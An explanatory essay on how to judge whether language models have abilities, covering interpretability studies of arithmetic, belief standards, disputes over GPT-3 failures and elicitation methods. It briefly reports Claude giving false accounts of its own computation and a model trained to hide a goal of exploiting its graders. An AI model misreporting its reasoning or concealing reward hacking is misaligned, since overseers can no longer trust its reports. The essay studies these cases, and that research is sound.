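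Part of the reasoning about arithmetic applies to other subjects. In any subject, a finite record never proves a general ability, and new cases are better evidence than familiar ones. But in addition, a tester can work out the correct answer to any sum, including one nobody has done before. Two people who disagree about much else can check a model's answer to a new 40-digit sum and agree on the score. If they ask the model what a new poem means, they may disagree about whether its answer is right, and then the test can't settle whether the model has the ability.

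Someone testing addition knows what makes a case harder, because a longer sum needs the same rule more times. A model that has the rule should manage longer sums, apart from slips. For story understanding, it is less clear what would count as applying the same ability more times. A longer story may need more memory, and a stranger one may need knowledge of another culture. A model that failed on either might still understand ordinary stories well.

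There may be no rule to learn. The essay on rule-following describes an old argument that neural networks couldn't master language because it depends on grammatical rules, which they are bad at learning. Language models now write fluently, so the author concludes that either networks can learn those rules or competence in a language doesn't consist in following them. If the second possibility also holds for understanding, whether a model has learned the rule may be the wrong question, and its failure to apply a rule without limit would tell us little about whether it understands.

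The comparison with arithmetic works best for abilities whose test questions have agreed answers. Suppose a woman puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and her son moves them to a shelf. Nearly everyone agrees that she will look for them in the drawer. A tester can write thousands of such stories, vary the people and objects, add a second move or a witness, and study the model's mistakes, much as with sums. If the model does well, the tester can claim that it predicts where people with mistaken beliefs will look, in the kinds of story tested. To claim that it understands people, the tester would also need agreement about which other questions belong on the test, and writing more stories like these would not produce that agreement.

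## Using a model's inner workings as evidence

A list of correct sums can't show whether a model remembered the answers or worked them out. A researcher who has a copy of the model can also record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and run the same sum again. Such experiments can rule out explanations that a test score leaves open, but they are much better at showing that a mechanism is present than that it is absent.

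### Finding a quantity and changing it

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adjusts it. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. Activations have no labels, so researchers first have to find out which ones carry a particular piece of information, such as the size of the first number in a sum.

One tool for this is a probe, a small separate program that researchers train to guess a piece of information from the model's activations alone. If the probe guesses well, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents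 the word.

Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing it and predicting the effect. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an example from the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised that answer, or it might first identify the state as Texas. The researchers found activity that seemed to stand for Texas and replaced it with activity that stood for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce.

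The same technique, called patching, works for arithmetic. A researcher runs the model on 21 + 17 and saves the activations. Then she runs it on 226 − 68 and substitutes the saved activations at one point in the network. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that part of the network helps to determine the answer. In ablation, she deletes the activations or replaces them with their average, and sees what the model can no longer do.

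### A small network that memorised first and generalised later

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most complete studies of this kind. The researchers trained a one-layer network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They used the numbers 0 to 112, wrapping back to 0 at 113, so 60 + 70 = 17.

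There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, as we would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

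The network had learned to add by turning numbers into positions on circles:

1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. It does this on five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. On each circle, it combines the positions of a and b to get the position of a + b, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine. Adding 113 brings the position back to where it started, so the clock arithmetic needs no extra step.
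3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
4. It adds up the scores from the five circles, and the answer with the highest total wins.

One circle wouldn't be enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. For 60 + 70, the circle with k = 14 gives the right answer, 17, a score of 1, but it gives a wrong answer, 25, a score of 0.998. The circle with k = 35 gives 25 a score of −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

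The answers alone would not suggest this method, so Nanda and colleagues needed good evidence for it. They found repeating wave patterns throughout the network, and the weights of its final stage almost exactly matched waves at the five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons (the network's individual computing units), 433 mostly followed a single frequency. In the strongest test, they deleted frequencies from the output. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the error, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Memorised answers would probably be spread over many frequencies, so if the network had still relied on them, removing the other frequencies should have greatly increased the error.

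The researchers could then follow the mechanism through training. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, the circular method developed, while the error on untrained sums hardly changed. The test score jumped only after that, when training removed the memorised answers. An examiner who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised, although it already had most of the general method. Millière and Rathkopf use this case to show that a general mechanism can be present while another process interferes with its results.

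*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a more efficient general one. They used this theory to predict two effects, then confirmed both. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to poor test scores when training continues on too little data. These confirmed predictions support the theory better than a good fit to existing results would, because they could have failed.

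The study also gives an unusually good answer to a sceptic who suspects a hidden exception like quus, because a researcher can check all 12,769 sums and knows how the network gets its answers. A researcher studying a language model has neither advantage, and Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more mechanisms for harder tasks. Analysing even the small network took a lot of manual work.

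### How larger models add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models with public parameters do arithmetic, using short problems such as 226 − 68, in which each number is a single token. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons followed simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. For 226 − 68, neurons following several such patterns each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest.

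If this account is right, switching off a rule should mainly hurt the problems it applies to. When the researchers tested this, accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model didn't fail completely, because other rules still contributed to the right answer. When the researchers switched off neurons belonging to several of the rules that applied to a problem, accuracy fell much further. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

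*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives an account that sounds quite different. The researchers tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. In all three, the activations for numbers lay roughly on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The height rises with the number, and the position around the staircase repeats at regular intervals. The researchers used intervals of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position that repeats every 10 gives the number's last digit, and the height gives its approximate size.

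On their account, a model places both numbers on the helix, combines them into the position of the sum, and reads off the answer. To test this, they replaced the real activations for a number with values calculated from the helix. For addition, this restored the score of the right answer about 86% as well as the real activations did, compared with only 37% for a polynomial curve with as many terms. Because a flexible enough shape can fit almost anything, they also fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, and it had no such effect.

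However, they couldn't isolate the step in which the model combines the two positions. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities, as the small network appears to, but they note that researchers have found another method in some networks trained on modular addition. They also say the helix may be only one of several methods a model uses at once.

The third account concerns how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic traced two parallel paths, one that estimates the answer and one that computes its last digit, so the model never has to carry a 1. Suppose the first path puts the answer between 88 and 97. The second gives a last digit of 5, because 6 + 9 = 15, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

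When asked how it got the answer, though, Claude describes carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. The method Claude describes is correct, and Claude may well use it when it writes out its working, but it isn't how the model got this answer. This is also a reason to be cautious about studies that ask models to state their rules in words, as Beger and colleagues did with ConceptARC, because the stated rule may not be the one that produced the grid.

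The two-path method also weakens an earlier inference that GPT-3 added column by column. The evidence was that many of its wrong sums looked like a failure to carry a 1. But a model that gets the last digit right and the rough size slightly wrong would also miss by exactly 10, so we can't tell from the wrong answers alone which method GPT-3 was using.

### Whether these accounts conflict

The first two studies both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so different models can't fully explain the disagreement. Part of it is about how to describe the same behavior. A neuron that follows a wave repeating every 10 might be most active when the answer ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the neuron as reading a position on the helix, while Nikankin and colleagues could describe it as applying a rule about answers ending in 5. The two paths Anthropic found in Claude, a different model, also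 resemble the helix's height and its 10-step circle.

The disagreement is about whether the parts form a single method. Nikankin and colleagues considered an earlier report of wave patterns in models' addition and regarded the waves as only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark see the waves as the core of an algorithm. To help decide between these views, a researcher could move the activity for one number three steps around the 10-step circle, leave the rest alone, and check whether the last digit of the answer increases by three. This should work for nearly every pair of numbers if the model has a single method, but fail unpredictably for some pairs if it has a loose collection of rules.

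Both could also be partly right. Millière and Rathkopf cite research showing that even a small, fully trained network can contain several interacting methods for modular addition, so a language model could easily combine a helix with unrelated rules.

### Does an unfamiliar method count as adding?

People don't add 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a last digit, or by using cosines, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that this shouldn't count against a model that does. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. They judge competence by how general and flexible the method is. A general algorithm that no human uses can be real competence in addition, but a giant table of memorised sums can't, because it doesn't help with sums that aren't in it.

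They expect the objection that human thinking is the right standard because it is the only undisputed example we have and models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but it doesn't follow that every competent system must work the way humans do.

The opposing view is that rules of thumb, rather than an ability to add, explain the models' success. Nikankin and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. A real algorithm for addition would work on any sum, which no rule of thumb is likely to do, and the models they studied make mistakes even on short problems. The researchers think better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to how developers design and train models. A sceptic can also argue that once the rules account for every right answer, the claim that the model can add explains nothing further.

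The small network clearly supports Millière and Rathkopf's view, because its method is entirely unlike ours and covers every sum in its range. The bag of heuristics is harder to judge, but it isn't a lookup table. In Llama3-8B, about 3,200 important neurons served roughly 500,000 possible additions with answers up to 1,000, so most of those neurons must help with many sums. If the rules combine to give correct answers to sums the model has never seen, they are a way of adding within that range. Accepting this explanation would then not require rejecting the ability, so it would fail Grzankowski and colleagues' first condition for a debunking explanation.

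Outside that range the sceptic has a much better case. Both sides judge a method by how far it generalises, and the mechanism can help to show where that generalisation ends. Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that its method for two-digit numbers may not carry over to larger ones. A tester who had seen only two-digit sums would otherwise have no reason to expect trouble there. The change gives her a good reason to test three-digit sums separately before claiming that the model can add them.

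### A standard for belief, set before looking

People can disagree about what a mechanism shows once they have seen it, just as they do about a test score, so it is better to agree on the standard of evidence first. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose a standard for the claim that a model has beliefs. They look for internal activity that marks statements as true or false and affects what the model writes. They look inside the model because some of the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. For example, an economist can offer a person money for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

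They set four conditions, each of which a candidate can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Condition | What it requires | Why it isn't enough alone, or is hard to test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The activity marks mostly true statements as true, on subjects the model should know about | It may track something else, such as what most Westerners believe |
| Coherence | Rewording a statement doesn't change the mark, and "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite marks | Other properties also follow these rules |
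| Uniformity | The same kind of activity marks truth for cities, numbers and other subjects | A model might track truth in a different way for each subject |
| Use | Changing the mark changes the model's output as a changed belief should | Nobody fully knows what a model does with its beliefs, if it has any |

An earlier attempt shows why accuracy is not enough without the other conditions. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Their statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", never contained the word "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. The probes had apparently picked up on something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

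Marks and Tegmark went further by testing whether a model used the activity that seemed to mark truth. They altered that activity while asking the model whether statements were true. If the model's answers systematically get worse when researchers do this, that is evidence that it was using the activity. But their work is also some evidence against uniformity, since the pattern for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

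The standard has drawbacks. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, so they can't use claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although people often want to know what a model makes of such claims. The uniformity condition is partly a matter of convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a model could track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single way of representing them. They also accept that on many accounts, belief requires no particular internal representation. Someone who holds such an account could agree that a model fails all four conditions and still say that it has beliefs.

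### Why finding nothing proves little

Most of these methods show only part of what a model does. Anthropic says that its tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needs several hours to understand the traced steps for a prompt of a few dozen words. *Circuit Tracing*, the paper that introduced the method, explains that researchers trace these steps in a "replacement model", which swaps some of the original model's parts for ones that are easier to interpret. The replacement only approximates the original, so some of the steps researchers see may not occur in the original model.

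Researchers also tend to study successes. Nikankin's team ran its patching experiments on problems the model had answered correctly, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark. This makes the results clearer but provides less evidence about what happens when the model fails. Researchers also have to decide what to look for. Nikankin's team defined its categories of rules by eye and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap was more than 60%. The team acknowledges that people may be imposing their own concepts on the model.

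Outsiders can't do any of this with many commercial models, because it requires access to the model itself. Anthropic could trace Claude because it owns the model. Millière and Buckner raise secrecy and reproducibility as general concerns about language model research. These concerns matter even more here, because a company may describe a mechanism that nobody else can check.

These limits matter most for claims that a mechanism is absent. When the researchers changed Texas to California and got Sacramento, they had good evidence of an intermediate step, even though they understood little else about the model. If they had found no such step, it might still have been in a part of the computation they couldn't see. Anthropic reports that when Claude is asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claims to have calculated it, but the trace shows no sign of a calculation. That is some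 evidence that the claim is false, but the method may have missed a calculation.

How much a failed search should count as evidence against a mechanism depends on how often the method finds mechanisms that exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model contains a mechanism, and that her method never reports one that isn't there. If the method finds 40% of the mechanisms that exist, then finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 38% (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50)). If it finds 95% of them, the probability drops to about 5%.

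Researchers can estimate that rate by searching models in which they already know what there is to find. Anthropic did something like this with a version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the programs that scored its answers during training. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found activity related to it. One success doesn't establish a detection rate, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

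Even a complete account of how a model answers one question leaves out other ways it might answer. The trace of 36 + 59 covers an answer Claude gave immediately. If the model writes out its steps, it may add in columns instead.

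## Deciding whether a failure shows inability

A wrong answer may show that a model lacks the ability being tested, but it may also come from a confusing prompt or a question that has no right answer. Anyone who concludes that the model can't do the task has to rule out such causes, but blaming one of them also requires evidence that it made a difference. Confusing prompts and questions with no right answer both came up as problems in 2020, soon after OpenAI introduced GPT-3.

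### The dispute over GPT-3

In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who helped design the Winograd test, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-3's comprehension of the world was "often seriously off". In one of their six examples, a person absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3's continuation of the story included "You are now dead."

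Marcus and Davis also published the full list of 157 passages they had tried, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. But they had first tried their passages on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every passage the game answered reasonably and kept no record of those. They disclosed this themselves and called their counts essentially meaningless.

Critics replied that the selection also made the list misleading, because there might have been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. Suppose a model handles 90% of passages well and a tester tries 700 of them. If she leaves out the 630 successes, her readers see only the 70 failures. Even one absurd mistake shows that a model sometimes makes them, but showing that it often does requires a failure rate, which such a list doesn't give.

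The critics also disputed some of the marks. In one passage, a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup with eyeglasses, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the story was already unrealistic, and GPT-3's training had prepared it to continue a strange story rather than correct it.

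The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed a general rule in July 2020: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Nearly every time GPT-3 seemed to fail, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, and concluded that the user had been at fault.

The first half of Gwern's rule needs a condition. A successful prompt is good evidence only if it also works on questions that the tester didn't use to find it. If a tester asks a yes-or-no question in ten different ways, a model that just guesses each time has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once.

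### Retesting old failures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried some of Marcus's examples on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet* (2022). Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. Of six that the original GPT-3 had failed, it got four right and earned half a point on another. For the GPT-2 prompts, Alexander also tried similar questions, to check that OpenAI hadn't added the right answers by hand.

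He concluded that particular failures tend to disappear within a year or two, but he didn't claim to have proved that GPT-3 was intelligent. He pointed out that a new version of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, could also fix its predecessor's silliest mistakes and still have nothing like human intelligence.

Marcus and Davis replied in Communications of the ACM that six questions are too few to measure improvement. Alexander had retested only questions that the older model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. When Marcus and Davis reran their whole list in June 2022, the share of right answers had risen only from 45% to 50%. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, there are seven frogs, but in 2022 it answered five. They added that an old failure often returns when someone rewords the question slightly,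 and that published questions may end up in a model's training data.

Chance makes it even harder to interpret a retest of only the questions a model failed. Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time. It will fail about 50 on the first run. If a tester reruns only those 50, the same model will get about 25 right, and she may report that half the failures are gone even though the model hasn't changed. When she tests a new model on those 50 questions, she can guard against this mistake by rerunning the old model on them too.

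Alexander's retests are evidence against inferring from one model's failure on a question that no model of its kind will ever answer it. Newer models answered at least nine of the fifteen prompts. Anyone who claims in 2026 that language models as such can't do something should therefore explain why that failure will last when these earlier ones didn't. But fifteen hand-picked prompts can't show how fast an ability improves. The retests also don't count against a claim about one release under stated conditions, because such a claim doesn't cover later models.

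Marcus and Davis point out that new failures are easy to find. This is good evidence that a model is unreliable but weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, because people also keep making mistakes in subjects they broadly understand.

### Auxiliary factors

An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may still ignore a mark on its face because it doesn't care about the mark. Millière and Rathkopf use this case to explain auxiliary factors and describe three kinds in language models: task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms.

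Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of task demands on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test whether a model could tell good grammar from bad, they used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They asked the model which sentence was more correct, and they also compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences without asking it anything.

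Models generally did better when Hu and Frank compared probabilities than when they asked the models directly. The gap tended to be smaller in larger models, though not in two of the five model families. Models in those two families did about as well as guessing when asked directly, so a tester who only asked would have concluded that they couldn't recognise bad grammar. Hu and Frank also tested one model on other tasks over the course of its training, and found that the less demanding method revealed abilities earlier.

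A less demanding test is one with fewer auxiliary demands, which are requirements beyond the ability being tested. Bigger numbers make an arithmetic test harder without adding an auxiliary demand, but turning the sum into a story also requires reading. Which demands are auxiliary depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can answer questions about grammar, understanding the question is part of the ability.

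Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, reached a similar result with six other models. They concluded that failures on prompted questions aren't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. Measuring the model's probabilities directly is better, but outsiders can't always do it. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the necessary probabilities from one of its models.

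Unequal preparation can also distort comparisons between models and people. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

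As an example of failure caused by limited computation, Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can process a sentence internally for a longer or shorter time before it answers. Geiping and colleagues gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and then needed larger jars. The model had to fill in what had been too big. It favoured "jars" after little processing and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. Its parameters and the question were the same both times, so the first answer didn't show that it couldn't answer correctly. Extra computation had a larger effect on GPT-5, whose multiplication score rose from 14.2% to 97.8% when it could reason at length.

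The small network that learned clock arithmetic is an example of interference, because memorised answers still kept its test score low when it already had most of a general method. Such cases are hard to detect from behaviour alone, and Millière and Rathkopf consider looking inside the model the most direct way to find out whether any auxiliary factor caused a failure.

### Letter strings with a scrambled alphabet

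If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l should become i j k m. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of these letter-string analogies. They concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

Because the usual alphabet appears very often in training data, Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) introduced a scrambled one, which includes the sequences b f z t n and p d i c s. The rule in one type of problem is to replace the last letter with the next one in this alphabet, so b f z t becomes b f z n, and p d i c becomes p d i s. GPT-3 did much worse than people on most problems of this sort.

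Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the test to many scrambled alphabets and some made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people got 75% right across all the alphabets and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell as the alphabets became less familiar. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether GPT-4 understood the new alphabets by asking it which letter came next or before, and it was almost always right.

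Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the failures to difficulty with counting. They argued that a model has to work out each letter's position in the list to solve these problems, and that language models are known to count badly. They tested this explanation with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people.

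Webb and colleagues responded in the right way, by testing their explanation for GPT-4's failure. But their comparison changed more than the ability to count. They told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. The extra reasoning may have helped as much as the counting. To separate these explanations, a tester could print each letter's position next to it and still demand only the answer, or let GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code.

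Lewis and Mitchell replied that people only need to know what "next" means in the scrambled alphabet, not that b is its sixth letter. Millière and Rathkopf think that people do have to keep track of how many steps to take, but that this takes little effort because they can look back at the list. That is plausible for problems that skip a letter. But counting is a weak explanation for failure on a problem that needs only the next letter, since GPT-4 could name the next letter when asked.

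Counting also doesn't obviously explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They gave people and models grids of digits with one cell missing. When the missing cell was always the last one, GPT-4 got 81% right and people got 72%. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4 got 48% and people got 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine cases Lewis and Mitchell checked. It may have done well on the original grids because it only had to continue the text, but that would need testing too.

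Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts and left reasoning models for later work. Their results are good evidence that unfamiliar versions of a problem easily caused GPT-4 to fail when it had to answer at once. They don't show what it could do if it worked through the problem before answering.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a broader negative claim in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, and concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

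They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: swap the red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty space.
- River Crossing: get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
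- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles of increasing difficulty and analysed 25 attempts at each level. The models had up to 64,000 tokens for each attempt, and a program checked every move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain level of difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that level, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving the models the method for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help.

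One reply was that the models had reached their output limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models were asked to write a short program to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing the moves. They did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens.

We can use the table below to work out how much this reply explains. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and we assume that writing each move takes ten tokens. The last column also assumes that the model gets the whole list of moves right 95% of the time with five disks and is equally likely to make an error at every move.

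| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 95% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 18% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0 |

Listing every move for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes more than 64,000 tokens, so failing at it under that limit shows nothing about planning. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, and almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were right with eight or more. The token limit doesn't explain this drop, because an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Random slips at a constant rate per move don't explain it either, because the model would still have solved eight disks about two times in three. Something else changed as the puzzles grew, and perhaps the model lost track of the disks or stopped trying to write the whole list.

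A tester could show the model positions from different points in a long solution and ask only for the next move. If the model were usually right, its trouble would be with keeping up a long list of moves, but if it were often wrong, it would have trouble with the method itself.

A model that fails to list the moves for Tower of Hanoi may still be able to write a program that produces them. The program doesn't prove that the model can plan, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for programming students and the model could have written the solution from memory. Anyone making a claim about a model's planning should therefore state whether writing a program counts.

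The other reply is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, and such a boat cannot get six or more pairs across. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a re-examination of Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing published a month later, also notes this problem. A model that correctly replied that there was no solution would still have been marked wrong.

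Those items should be thrown out, but they don't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it could manage 31 moves in Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* argues instead that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, while other puzzles require a search among many possible moves. On either explanation, failure on this small puzzle is better evidence of a weakness in planning than failure on the tall towers.

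The evidence still supports a narrower claim than the paper's. Without tools, the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions, and at least one failed at a short planning puzzle.

### One model with two scores

The harness can matter as much as the prompt. Suppose a company's model has to solve puzzles by acting in an unfamiliar environment. It scores 60% with the test organiser's standard harness and 95% with one that the company designed. The company's harness controls which earlier information stays in the model's context as it works.

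The lower score, 60%, is the limit of the model with that harness, but someone who saw only that score might take it for the limit of the model itself. The standard harness is still the better choice for comparing companies' models, because it tests them all in the same way. The higher score is more relevant to a claim about what this model can do at its best.

A sceptic could object that the company's software did part of the work. The strength of that objection depends on what the software contributes. Keeping useful notes available to the model is like giving a person pen and paper, but supplying the rules of the puzzles would be giving away answers. A tester could check this by running a much weaker model with the same software. If that model also scored close to 95%, the software would probably be solving the puzzles.

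### When excuses make ability unfalsifiable

A model's defender can always suggest another auxiliary factor to explain a failure. If five untested factors each have an independent 30% chance of being a correct explanation, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. By adding more factors, a defender could explain away any failure, so no result would count against the claim that the model has the ability. Chen, Belkin and colleagues find the same fault in sceptics who retreat each time a model succeeds.

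The linguist Roni Katzir holds that a model's failures are failures of competence. In 2023 he argued that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. Hu and Levy explain that he relied on asking ChatGPT which of two sentences was better formed.

There is a good argument for Katzir's view. When a person loses track of a long nested sentence, we blame memory because we know that people have limited memories and that they do better with time and paper. Without similar evidence about a model, an appeal to hidden competence is just a guess. But we do have such evidence for some failures. Lampinen's examples and Hu and Frank's comparison of probabilities both improved the scores without giving away the answers. Katzir's view is a reasonable starting point for a failure that nobody has investigated, but we should drop it when a test shows that an auxiliary factor contributed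 to the failure.

Millière and Rathkopf's discussion of grammar suggests that a factor can excuse a model's failure only if it actually lowers the score and is independent of the ability under test. An experiment can check the first condition. Checking the second requires people to agree on what the ability includes, and Webb and colleagues disagreed with Lewis and Mitchell about that.

Each excuse should therefore come with a test that could defeat it:

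| Excuse | Test | Result that counts against the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| The question was confusing | Check that the model can follow the same instructions on a trivial task | It follows them there but still fails the real questions |
| People had more practice | Give the model the examples that people received | Its score stays low |
| It had too little room to work | Allow written steps and more tokens | Its score stays low, and few attempts reach the limit |
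| It can't count | Supply the counts | Its score stays low with the counts in front of it |
| The answer was too long | Ask for single steps from the middle of the answer | It gets many single steps wrong |
| The harness lost information | Keep the information available throughout | It has the information and still fails |

If the score rises in one of these tests, the tester still has to check that she didn't supply the ability herself. If she gave the model a worked example, she should also try one of the same length that illustrates a different skill. If both examples raise the score, that suggests the model needed help with the format. If only the relevant example does, the result is harder to interpret, because the example may have taught the model the method.

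### An elicitation procedure

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance. The steps below start with faults in the test and end with the changes most likely to teach the model something new.

1. Check that every question has an answer and that the scoring accepts all correct ones. Have someone solve the questions under the same rules.
2. Divide the questions into a practice set and a final set, and put the final set away.
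3. Run each practice question several times, and read the wrong answers for signs of misread instructions, lost information or answers cut short.
4. Reword the instructions, and give the model the practice that people would get.
5. Simplify the form of the answer, for example by letting the model choose between options. If its probabilities are available, compare those too.
6. Let it write out its steps, and raise the token limit until few attempts reach it.
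7. Add tools and a better harness, if the claim allows them.
8. Train the model further on similar questions, if the claim covers what it could do after training.
9. Run the best version once on the final set.

The tester should first change one thing at a time, so that she knows what helped. She should then try the helpful changes together, because a model may need both clearer instructions and more room to answer. She should test the prompt she chooses on a final set of new questions, because it may have scored best by luck. If she tries 20 prompts that all have a true success rate of 50%, on 100 questions each, the best will score about 59% by chance. On new questions, it will probably score about 50%.

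She also needs to decide in advance when to stop. Otherwise she could stop at the first failure or keep going until the model passes, depending on which result she wants. A reasonable rule is to stop when she has tested every excuse on an agreed list and three further changes in a row have each added less than five points. With 400 practice questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so smaller gains could easily be chance. The list should include suggestions from someone who expects the model to succeed. If wrongly concluding "it can't" would have serious consequences, she should ask for more suggestions and try harder before she stops.

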